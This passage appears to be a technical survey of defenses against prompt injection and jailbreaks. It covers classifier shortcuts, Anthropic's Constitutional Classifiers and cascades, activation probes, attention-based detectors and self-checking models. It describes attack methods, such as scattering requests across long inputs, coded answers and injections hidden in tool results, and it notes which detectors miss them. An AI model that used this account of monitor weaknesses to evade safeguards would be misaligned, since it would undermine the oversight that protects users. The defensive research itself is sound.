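A classifier trained with cross-entropy can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the two classes in the training data, even one that has little to do with what makes a text an attack. Suppose the word "ignore" appears in 20% of PIGuard's training attacks (about 3,133) and 0.2% of its harmless texts (about 122). A classifier that used only this word would minimize its loss by giving every text that contains it a score of 0.96. But at the same rates, in a million real inputs with 100 attacks, the word would appear in 20 attacks and about 2,000 harmless inputs.

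Li and Liu found this shortcut in a popular free classifier from the company ProtectAI. They gave it a programmer's question about whether a warning in some code could be ignored. The classifier labelled the question an injection, and its attention weights, which measure how strongly the network draws on each token, were concentrated on "ignore".

To measure the problem, they built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences full of words common in attacks:

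1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then subtracted one rank from the other. A word that ranks 30th among attacks and 2,000th among harmless prompts has a difference of 1,970 and becomes a candidate.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed candidates with no particular link to attacks. Three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 trigger words.
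3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one trigger word, 113 containing two and 113 containing three.
4. GPT-4o-mini and then human reviewers checked the sentences for anything that could act as an injection.

NotInject contains only harmless sentences, so every flag is a false alarm. The first Prompt Guard let through only 3 of the 339 sentences at its default setting, and ProtectAI's classifier let through 192. Li and Liu compare such results with random guessing, which would let through half, but this comparison can mislead because a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model for spotting dangerous content, let through 338 but caught only 28% of the attacks in the accompanying tests.

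Li and Liu reduce over-defense in PIGuard with a method they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free. They first train the classifier in the usual way, then feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can hardly be an attack, so any token the classifier flags must have become a trigger. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of one to three of the flagged tokens. Li and Liu add these sentences to the training data and train a new classifier from scratch.

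They also measured what each step contributed. One figure in the table, the 74.8%, follows from their published average.

| Training | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless inputs passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus 435 attacks in unusual formats | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Plus 1,000 trigger-token sentences, continuing from the trained classifier | 68.1% | 82.1% | 74.8% |
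| Plus the same sentences, training from the beginning | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The 435 extra attacks were less than 1% of the data, yet they raised detection by almost six points and made over-defense considerably worse. Continuing to train the existing classifier on the corrective sentences did little to remove the shortcut. Training a new classifier from scratch removed it and improved all three measures at once, which changing the threshold could not have done. A more general technique for suppressing shortcuts passed nearly as many NotInject sentences (86.7%), but detection fell to 65.5%.

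The gain on NotInject may overstate how much over-defense fell. Li and Liu kept the test sentences out of the training data, but the same model generated both sets with a similar method, so PIGuard may partly have learned that style of sentence. They also caution that NotInject may not represent specialized fields such as medicine and finance. PIGuard still flagged about 14% of the other harmless inputs at its default threshold, far too many for a gateway that blocks every flagged input.

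An operator can improve a classifier by training it on text from the application where it will be used, as Meta recommends for Prompt Guard 2. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) generated attacks and harmless inputs to fit particular contexts. They report that a classifier trained on both missed far fewer attacks in those contexts and raised far fewer false alarms.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

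Prompt Guard 2 checks for attempts to override instructions, whether or not the request is dangerous, while other classifiers check whether the content is dangerous. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to sort both prompts and responses by a list of risks. Meta's documentation now lists a fourth version of the model. Such a classifier can stop a jailbreak without recognizing the trick, as long as the dangerous subject remains visible.

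Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers develop this approach further for a few severe risks, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that unlock detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in January 2025. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to restrict. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. The permitted categories teach the classifier not to flag everything about chemistry.

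Anthropic uses the rules to generate training data. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates variations of the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. A third model writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Anthropic also adds a large amount of ordinary harmless text, collected from contractors rather than from its users' conversations. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate a new dataset without waiting for real attacks.

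The 2025 system uses two classifiers, both language models trained on this data. The input classifier reads the user's whole message and predicts a label as its next token. It learns to block dangerous requests and attempts to set up a code that would disguise the answer.

The output classifier works while the target model is writing. At every token it estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the software stops the answer when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Its training loss adds up the cross-entropy over every partial answer:

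L = λ × L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

Here *T* is the length of the answer, *y* is the label of the complete answer, *p_k* is the estimate after *k* tokens, and BCE is the earlier cross-entropy loss. *L_next* is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, included as a stabilizer with weight λ.

An answer does not resume once the classifier stops it, so only the highest estimate so far matters during use. Sharma and colleagues wanted training to reflect this, but a loss on the running maximum adjusts the network through only one token at a time, which can make training unstable. They therefore started with a loss on each token's estimate and gradually shifted to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

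An early prototype tuned for robustness was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content, used smaller models and searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. With rules about chemical weapons, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. It increased computation by 23.7%.

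The increase was larger on questions about chemistry, which users of a general chat service seldom ask. The rules also make a big difference. Under the broader constitution that covered all four kinds of weapon, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. A refusal rate therefore depends on the rules and the users as well as the classifier.

### Judging the whole exchange

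Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in this design before building its successor in January 2026. An attacker could scatter a request across a long, innocent-looking input and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer in a way that only the input explained, for instance by using harmless names for chemicals.

A classifier that reads only the input or only the output can miss harm that depends on the combination of the two. For example, an answer that tells the user to mix two food flavorings is harmless if the user asked for a cake recipe, but the same words might be dangerous if an earlier message gave "flavoring" a second meaning. A classifier that reads only the output has to give both answers the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them. The input alone is not enough to identify the harm either, because people often assign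 made-up names for games, puzzles and fiction.

The successor replaces the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time together with the preceding conversation. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training. In tests with paid attackers, serious vulnerabilities per query fell by slightly more than half.

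Disguises of this kind also make the target model less useful to the attacker. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not reassured, because the large gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, because a larger model had to process both sides of every conversation. The earlier design used a smaller model to read outputs.

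### How the cascade cuts the cost

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one and passed on only suspicious exchanges. In such a two-stage cascade, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂

where *c₁* and *c₂* are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of traffic that reaches the second.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it from the first stage. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade itself for roughly a factor of two.

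The next saving had to come from the first stage, which would use 0.33 units of compute even if no traffic reached the second. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the first-stage model with a probe, which reads activations that the target model has already computed and needs almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 units, a factor of eight. For the exchanges it sends on, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the second classifier's.

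| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system scored real conversations without affecting them. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe escalated were ultimately flagged.

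In the table, the final system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older two-classifier design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Much of that larger drop probably comes from stricter thresholds and retraining. Cunningham and colleagues set the two-classifier design's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, while the 2025 version had much looser limits, up to 5% on some WildChat queries. The main gains of the new architecture are lower compute use and greater robustness.

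The first stage can screen for topics instead of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a fast classifier that only decides whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and sends those that do to a second classifier that uses more compute. Disguising a request's intent does not get it past the first classifier if the topic is still recognizable, but that classifier also sends on harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework questions.

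### Newer models and broader rules

How often safeguards trigger depends heavily on where their rules draw the line, as Anthropic's more recent models show. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced a model with deliberately cautious safeguards, which triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges. Flagged queries now go to a less capable model instead of being refused, so a false alarm disrupts the user less.

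Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that almost all biology queries initially went to a weaker model, and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that using a very broad classifier let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than a precise one would have. With advice from outside experts, it then rewrote the constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses are exempt. By August, biology queries fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. That is a large gain for users, but a narrower rule reduces the number of flags even if the classifier is no better at distinguishing harmful queries from harmless ones.

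Retraining can also block a specific attack quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how the company trained a new classifier after someone reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure gives little indication of how well the classifier would block new techniques.

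Some false alarms will remain because requests for legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen. Anthropic deals with such cases partly by checking who is asking. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has the cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

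### Inputs meant to cause false answers

Constitutional Classifiers screen for dangerous subject matter, which most false answers do not contain. If an attacker plants a page with the wrong museum hours and a model repeats them, judging the question and answer together does not help, because the same exchange would be correct if the page were true. A detector needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as other pages about the museum. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard would probably miss the planted page too, since it contains no instruction.

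Anthropic's method of building training data could also work for attacks that do contain instructions. A developer could write a rule against text in a document that tells an assistant how to answer, then generate examples that break the rule and harmless examples that resemble them, such as a security lecture that quotes an injection. A classifier that reads the input and output together would also help. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the reply recommends an unrelated product, the mismatch suggests that the model followed someone else's instruction.

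A cascade could make slow fact-checking practical by reserving it for answers that a fast classifier selects. But a false opening time looks like a true one, so the classifier would have no basis for flagging it. It could instead select by topic, as OpenAI's filter does, and send answers about medicine or payments for a closer check.

The low refusal rates are unlikely to carry over to classifiers that check factual claims or instructions. A classifier can flag detailed questions about weapons while affecting few other users because such questions are rare in ordinary traffic. But nearly every document a model reads contains factual claims, and many contain instructions, such as recipes and emails asking for a reply.

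## Signals inside the model

Anthropic's probe is one of several detectors that read the target model's intermediate results, which often differ between manipulated and clean inputs. These results can show both what a piece of text contains and how the model is using it.

### Activations, layers and attention

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each token enters as a list of numbers called an embedding, and every layer computes another list and adds it to the running total. The total after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. It usually contains thousands of numbers, which reflect both which word the token is and what it means in context.

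Tokens affect one another through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and a small model may have a few hundred. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head mixes in information from those tokens in these proportions. The model computes the first word of its reply from the activation of the last prompt token, so that activation must contain whatever information the first word depends on. Several detectors therefore read only that position.

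### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier whose input is activations instead of text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *z* = w · h + b is the logit. Suppose an activation *h* had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (1.5, 0.5, −1) with *b* = −1. The logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

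To train a probe, a developer runs the target model on labelled inputs, saves the activations, and adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the cross-entropy loss. The target model does not change. A linear probe can succeed only if the activations of the two classes lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Its success does not show what separates the two classes, because the probe may have learned which dataset an example came from.

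Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Averaging over neighboring tokens

Anthropic's 2026 probe, the first stage of its cascade, scores every token of an exchange. One high score is enough to flag the exchange, so the probe has many chances to raise a false alarm, as does a detector that checks a long document in many windows.

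Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average logit over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −4. The last token alone would give a probability of 0.9997, but the average logit over all 16 tokens is −3.25, which gives 0.04. A harmful passage that scores 3 on all 16 tokens averages 3, which gives 0.95. When running, the system uses an exponential moving average, which works similarly but stores only one number between tokens.

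The training labels are a further difficulty because they describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words before one turns to a dangerous topic. An ordinary loss would push the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the average logit, so a token with an average logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. A low score on the harmless opening then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a great deal.

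On about 7,000 exchanges from paid attackers, the probe performed nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's scores correlated less with the fine-tuned classifier's scores than a second text classifier's scores did, so the probe is better to combine with that classifier than another text classifier is.

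### Short attacks in very long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe scores every token in a prompt and combines the scores into one verdict. Averaging the scores fails when the harmful part of the prompt is short. If 500 harmful tokens score 6 and the other 999,500 score −2, the average is −1.996, practically the same as the −2 for a harmless prompt.

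To test this, the team hid harmful requests among whole code repositories in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%.

The team's MultiMax design takes the highest score from each of the probe's heads, so harmless text cannot dilute a harmful passage. It found nearly all the hidden requests but also flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. Another design computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Like Anthropic's averaging, this limits the effect of a single odd token.

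| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

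The overall error covers further test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem but was 22 times as expensive. None of the new designs helped much with attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

Kramár and colleagues then paired the ten-token-window probe with a prompted classifier, a general language model that receives the input and instructions for judging it. The pair uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the prompts in between. When Flash judged 8% of prompts, the pair had a lower error than either had alone, although the error bars are wide. With another setting, the pair still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the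 cost. Google has since put misuse probes into Gemini products.

### Locating harm within a session

An agent's work may include hours of harmless activity, so a single verdict for a whole prompt is a poor guide for intervening. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe from the company Reflection AI that tries to identify the harmful part. They divided conversations into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and had a language model label every chunk in several steps. If the target model refuses a harmful request, the request should score high and the refusal low.

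The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running summary of the conversation, which it updates at every token. Earlier messages can therefore affect its score without being reprocessed. With 10,000 training chunks, it did about as well as a probe without this memory, but it improved more with further data, up to about a million chunks.

With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a large open model that read the text instead, detected 72.7%. The comparison gave the probe an advantage because the same labelling procedure produced its training data and the test labels. Kimi K3 had no special training and classified each chunk in a single call. On isolated requests from a public benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

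In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than 2% of the sessions flagged at the probe's rate would be malicious, even if the probe caught every malicious session. The probe is therefore better suited to triggering a closer check than to ending sessions. Alfano and colleagues found that the probe reduced the target model's output speed by 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model.

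### Attention moving away from the instruction

The probes above look for dangerous subject matter, which most prompt injections lack. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, look instead for a change in how the model uses its input. They found that under an injection, certain heads attend less to the operator's instruction and more to the attacker's, which they call the distraction effect. Their method works as follows:

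1. It runs the target model on 30 random sentences along with an instruction to say a certain word. It then repeats this with a crude injection added to each sentence.
2. For every head, it measures how much attention the last prompt token gives to the instruction, A(instruction), and to the data, A(data). The head's focus is A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(data)).
3. It keeps only the heads whose average focus on clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, is still higher than their average focus under attack plus four standard deviations.
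4. For a new input, it averages the focus of these heads and flags the input if the average is below a threshold.

Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction and 0.1 to the data, so its focus is 0.75. If an injection reverses these amounts, the focus falls to 0.25. Hung and colleagues report AUROC scores up to 10% higher than those of earlier detectors on two collections of injections. They also report that heads chosen with the random sentences work on other kinds of text.

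Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on five open models and found that it did much worse on agents. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on short, single-turn injections but 0.57, barely better than guessing, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the results of an agent's tools. They had only 51 AgentDojo examples, so the exact figure is uncertain. But in Llama 3 8B, the one model they plotted, the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. They attribute the failure to the length and structure of tool results.

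The selection rule also discards useful evidence. In the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of heads attended more to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo attack was present, and Attention Tracker uses none of these heads. Kawasaki and Lee propose a variant, AttnDA, that uses every head and weights each by the difference between its average focus on attacked and clean inputs, relative to how much its focus varies. AttnDA scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on examples from the same benchmark, but only 0.62 after training on synthetic sentences. An operator who wants to use either method with an agent therefore needs examples from that agent.

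Hung and colleagues say detection needs almost no extra computation, since the model computes its attention anyway. However, the fast software that most systems use does not keep the attention weights. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, keeping them raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a 2,048-token input, although they expect saving only the last token's weights to reduce this.

### Directions that indicate an attack

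*PIShield* (2025) trains a linear probe to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones, using the final prompt token's activation at the layer that best separates them. The probe needs labelled examples, and it may flag legitimate instructions in the data because it responds to any text that resembles an instruction.

PVDetector needs no examples of attacks. It protects agents with a narrow purpose, such as a recipe assistant that should decline everything else. The attacker is the user, who adds manipulative text to a forbidden request, so the attacks resemble jailbreaks more than instructions planted in a document. Wang and colleagues first run the model on 30 pairs of requests, one forbidden and one permitted. At each layer they compute the average difference between the final-token activations:

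v = average of (h_forbidden − h_permitted)

The vector *v* is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents breaking the agent's rules. A new input's score at that layer is the component of its activation *h* along *v*, (h · v) / ‖v‖. PVDetector combines the scores from the layers where forbidden and permitted requests differ most, and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold. Attacks lowered the scores of forbidden requests, but not to the level of permitted ones.

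The table gives results for a recipe assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. The range covers ten test sets, made from five attack methods and two sources of forbidden requests.

| Detector | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks missed | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.9% | 3–100% | 0.11 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 0% | 0.7–91% | 0.05 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 0–99% | 0.05 |
| JailGuard | 0.9% | 36–93% | 12.4 |
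| DataSentinel | 40% | 3–39% | 1.45 |
| Attention Tracker | 2.4% | 0–5% | 1.59 |
| PVDetector | 0.9% | 0% | 0.11 |

The perfect detection rate warrants some caution because all the harmless requests were about recipes and all the attacks asked for something else. A detector that recognized only the topic could have done just as well. The test does not show whether PVDetector would catch an injection hidden in a real recipe. The direction also depends partly on the agent. When Wang and colleagues used a direction from a trip-planning agent to protect the recipe assistant, PVDetector missed 27% of the attacks made with one of the five methods.

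Some detectors use gradients instead of activations. A gradient measures how much a slight change in each parameter would change the model's loss. *GradSafe* (2024) detects unsafe prompts by using cosine similarity to compare their gradients on a set of safety-critical parameters with those of a few known unsafe prompts. It requires no further training of the model. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this comparison is error-prone because it depends on the direction of the gradients, and proposes a comparison that ignores their signs. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the model, which ordinary use does not.

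### Present, recognized or obeyed

A model can fail to recognize an injection in its input, or recognize it and still follow it. Suppose a job application contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The model recognizes the injection if its reasoning or activations identify the instruction as an attack, and follows it if it approves the candidate because of the instruction.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect only whether an injection was present. They ran agents on AgentDojo, about 61,600 times for most models, and labelled each turn by whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probe reads the activation just before the model replies. In the strictest test, the agent's environment, its standing instructions and the wording of the attacks were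 all new to the probe. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly inflated, because Dong and colleagues used results from this same test to choose which layer to report for each model.

These results are much better than Kawasaki and Lee's own activation probes achieved, which averaged 0.58 on datasets they were not trained on. The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference. Kawasaki and Lee had at most a few dozen AgentDojo examples, while Dong and colleagues had tens of thousands of labelled turns per model. When trained on small datasets, Dong and colleagues' probes also did well in familiar settings and worse in new ones.

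Even a strong internal signal that an injection is present does not keep the model safe. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had received an injection and the probe had flagged it. Gupta and Tembey (2026) report in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the model explicitly recognized the risk in 47.0% of these turns but took a non-defensive action. In another 30.9%, it did not discuss the risk.

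Gupta and Tembey tested which of five internal signals detect successful attacks. They ran 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Every input consisted of a trusted task followed by external content. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, judged each response twice and counted an attack as successful only if the response clearly carried out the attacker's request. By this measure, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

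Three of the signals are Attention Tracker, PIShield and the exposure probe of Dong and colleagues. The fourth adapts the role probes of Ye and colleagues to measure how far the model represents the external content as a system prompt. The fifth uses the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method that translates intermediate activations into words the model might be about to produce. Its detector looks for words such as "injection" and "fraud" and also reads the first 20 tokens of the reply, so part of the check happens after the model has started replying. The table gives the AUROC of each signal against the harmless inputs.

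| Signal | Qwen: all attacks | Qwen: successful | Qwen: unsuccessful | Gemma: all attacks | Gemma: successful | Gemma: unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
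| Jacobian lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield have almost the same overall score but catch different attacks. Attention Tracker scores 0.949 on successful attacks and 0.691 on unsuccessful ones, while PIShield scores 0.637 and 0.898. On Gemma, PIShield has by far the best overall score, but Attention Tracker is better at detecting successful attacks.

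Gupta and Tembey suggest an explanation. A blatant injection is easy to recognize, so it produces a strong signal in a detector trained to tell whether an injection is present, but the model is also likely to reject it. A subtler attack may produce a weak signal in such a detector and still control the reply. Attention Tracker measures how much the last prompt token draws on the external content compared with the trusted task, and the model has to draw on that content to obey instructions in it.

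The successful attacks may also differ from the others in wording, length or type. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with versions strengthened by adding text that presents the injected instruction as authoritative. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so the detectors may be responding partly to the added text. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where the pattern is the same, so the added text cannot be the whole explanation.

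Gupta and Tembey also had to adapt several methods. For example, the exposure probe had been trained on agents' tool results, but they used it to score single prompts. Conditions were easier for Attention Tracker than in Kawasaki and Lee's AgentDojo test, because a fixed format marked exactly where the trusted task ended. Gupta and Tembey set no thresholds, so their results do not show how many attacks each signal would detect at an acceptable false-positive rate.

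A developer can also train a probe to predict whether the model will obey an attack. Gupta and Tembey cite *BASIS* (2026), in which a probe trained to detect attacks separated them perfectly from clean inputs but predicted which ones would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on success reached 0.953. In the tests by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, however, success was harder to predict than the presence of an attack, with AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891 for success and 0.959 to 0.976 for presence.

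Detecting an injection can still prevent the model from obeying it if the system acts on the detection. Dong and colleagues insert a short passage about injections at the start of the model's reasoning when their probe's score exceeds 0.5, and keep doing so for the next three turns. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the passage at every turn worked about as well against attacks, but Qwen3.5-27B then completed only 82.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 89.7% when the probe triggered the insertion and 92.4% with no defense. A false alarm adds a few sentences to the model's reasoning but does not block the user.

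### What access each method needs

All these methods require access to the target model's internals, which Gupta and Tembey consider realistic for an operator who runs an open model. A customer who uses a commercial model through an API usually gets only text back, so the provider would have to run the detector.

| Method | What it reads | What it needs for setup |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI probes | Activations at every token | Large labelled collections of harmful and harmless text |
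| Attention Tracker | Attention weights of the last prompt token, and where the trusted instruction is | 30 clean and 30 attacked sentences |
| PIShield | Final-token activation at one layer | Labelled clean and injected prompts |
| PVDetector | Final-token activations at several layers | 30 pairs of permitted and forbidden requests |
| Exposure probe | Activation just before the reply, at one layer | Agent runs with every turn labelled |
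| Role probe | Activations across the untrusted text | Ordinary web text under different role tags |
| Jacobian lens detector | Activations in the prompt and early reply | Ordinary text for the lens, labelled pairs for the detector |
| GradSafe | Gradients from a backward pass | A few example prompts |

A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. Customers of closed models can't access the activations, but they may be able to run a small open model alongside the closed one and probe that instead. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read transcripts of other models' agent runs and applied Qwen3-8B's probe to the resulting activations. It detected injections about as well as the probes built for those other models. This approach requires processing all the text a second time, and it would show whether an injection is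 present but not whether the closed model is about to follow it.

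## Models that check inputs and their own answers

In self-checking, a language model judges whether an input or an answer looks manipulated. The checker may be the target model or a different one. Customers can use self-checking with a closed model that they reach only through an API, because it doesn't require access to the model's activations. The simplest form needs no training data, only an instruction to the checker.

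### What the checking model sees

Self-checking procedures differ mainly in what text the checker receives. The table compares four procedures using the example of an assistant that scores job applications, where one application contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

| The checker sees | Typical question | Possible sign of the attack | Likely to be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input alone | Does this text contain an instruction to a model? | A sentence addressed to an assistant | False statements without any instruction |
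| The input and the user's task | Does anything here interfere with the task? | An instruction to approve, when the task is to score | False statements that fit the task |
| The finished answer | Is this answer harmful or off the task? | An approval where there should be a score | A wrong score in the right format |
| Several sampled answers | Do the answers agree? | Scores that change from run to run | An attack that works every time |

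A checker that sees only the input can run before the target model and needs only one call. But it may flag legitimate instructions, such as an email's request for a reply by Friday. Knowing the user's task helps the checker distinguish these from attacks. If the user wants a summary of the email, the summary should include the request for a reply, but a sentence telling an assistant to forward the inbox has no legitimate purpose. To know the task, the checker needs access to the conversation, which a gateway that screens one text at a time doesn't have.

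Checking the finished answer works best when the answer is visibly bad, as with most jailbreaks. Sampling several answers requires an extra call for each one.

### Judging the finished answer

*LLM Self Defense* (2023) was an early method of this kind, designed to stop jailbreaks:

1. The target model answers the user's prompt as usual.
2. Software inserts the answer into a fixed template that asks whether the text is harmful.
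3. A second instance of a language model, which may be a copy of the target model, replies yes or no.
4. The software releases the answer or withholds it.

The second instance does not have to read the user's prompt, so it need not be exposed to the role-play script or string of odd tokens that misled the target model.

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) notes that this early work tested few models on attacked inputs and did not compare them with content-screening services. In its own experiments, ordinary language models accurately identified attacked inputs and outputs, even with adversarial suffixes that made Llama Guard and the screening services fail. The checker could also be attacked, but even then self-evaluation was the strongest defense compared.

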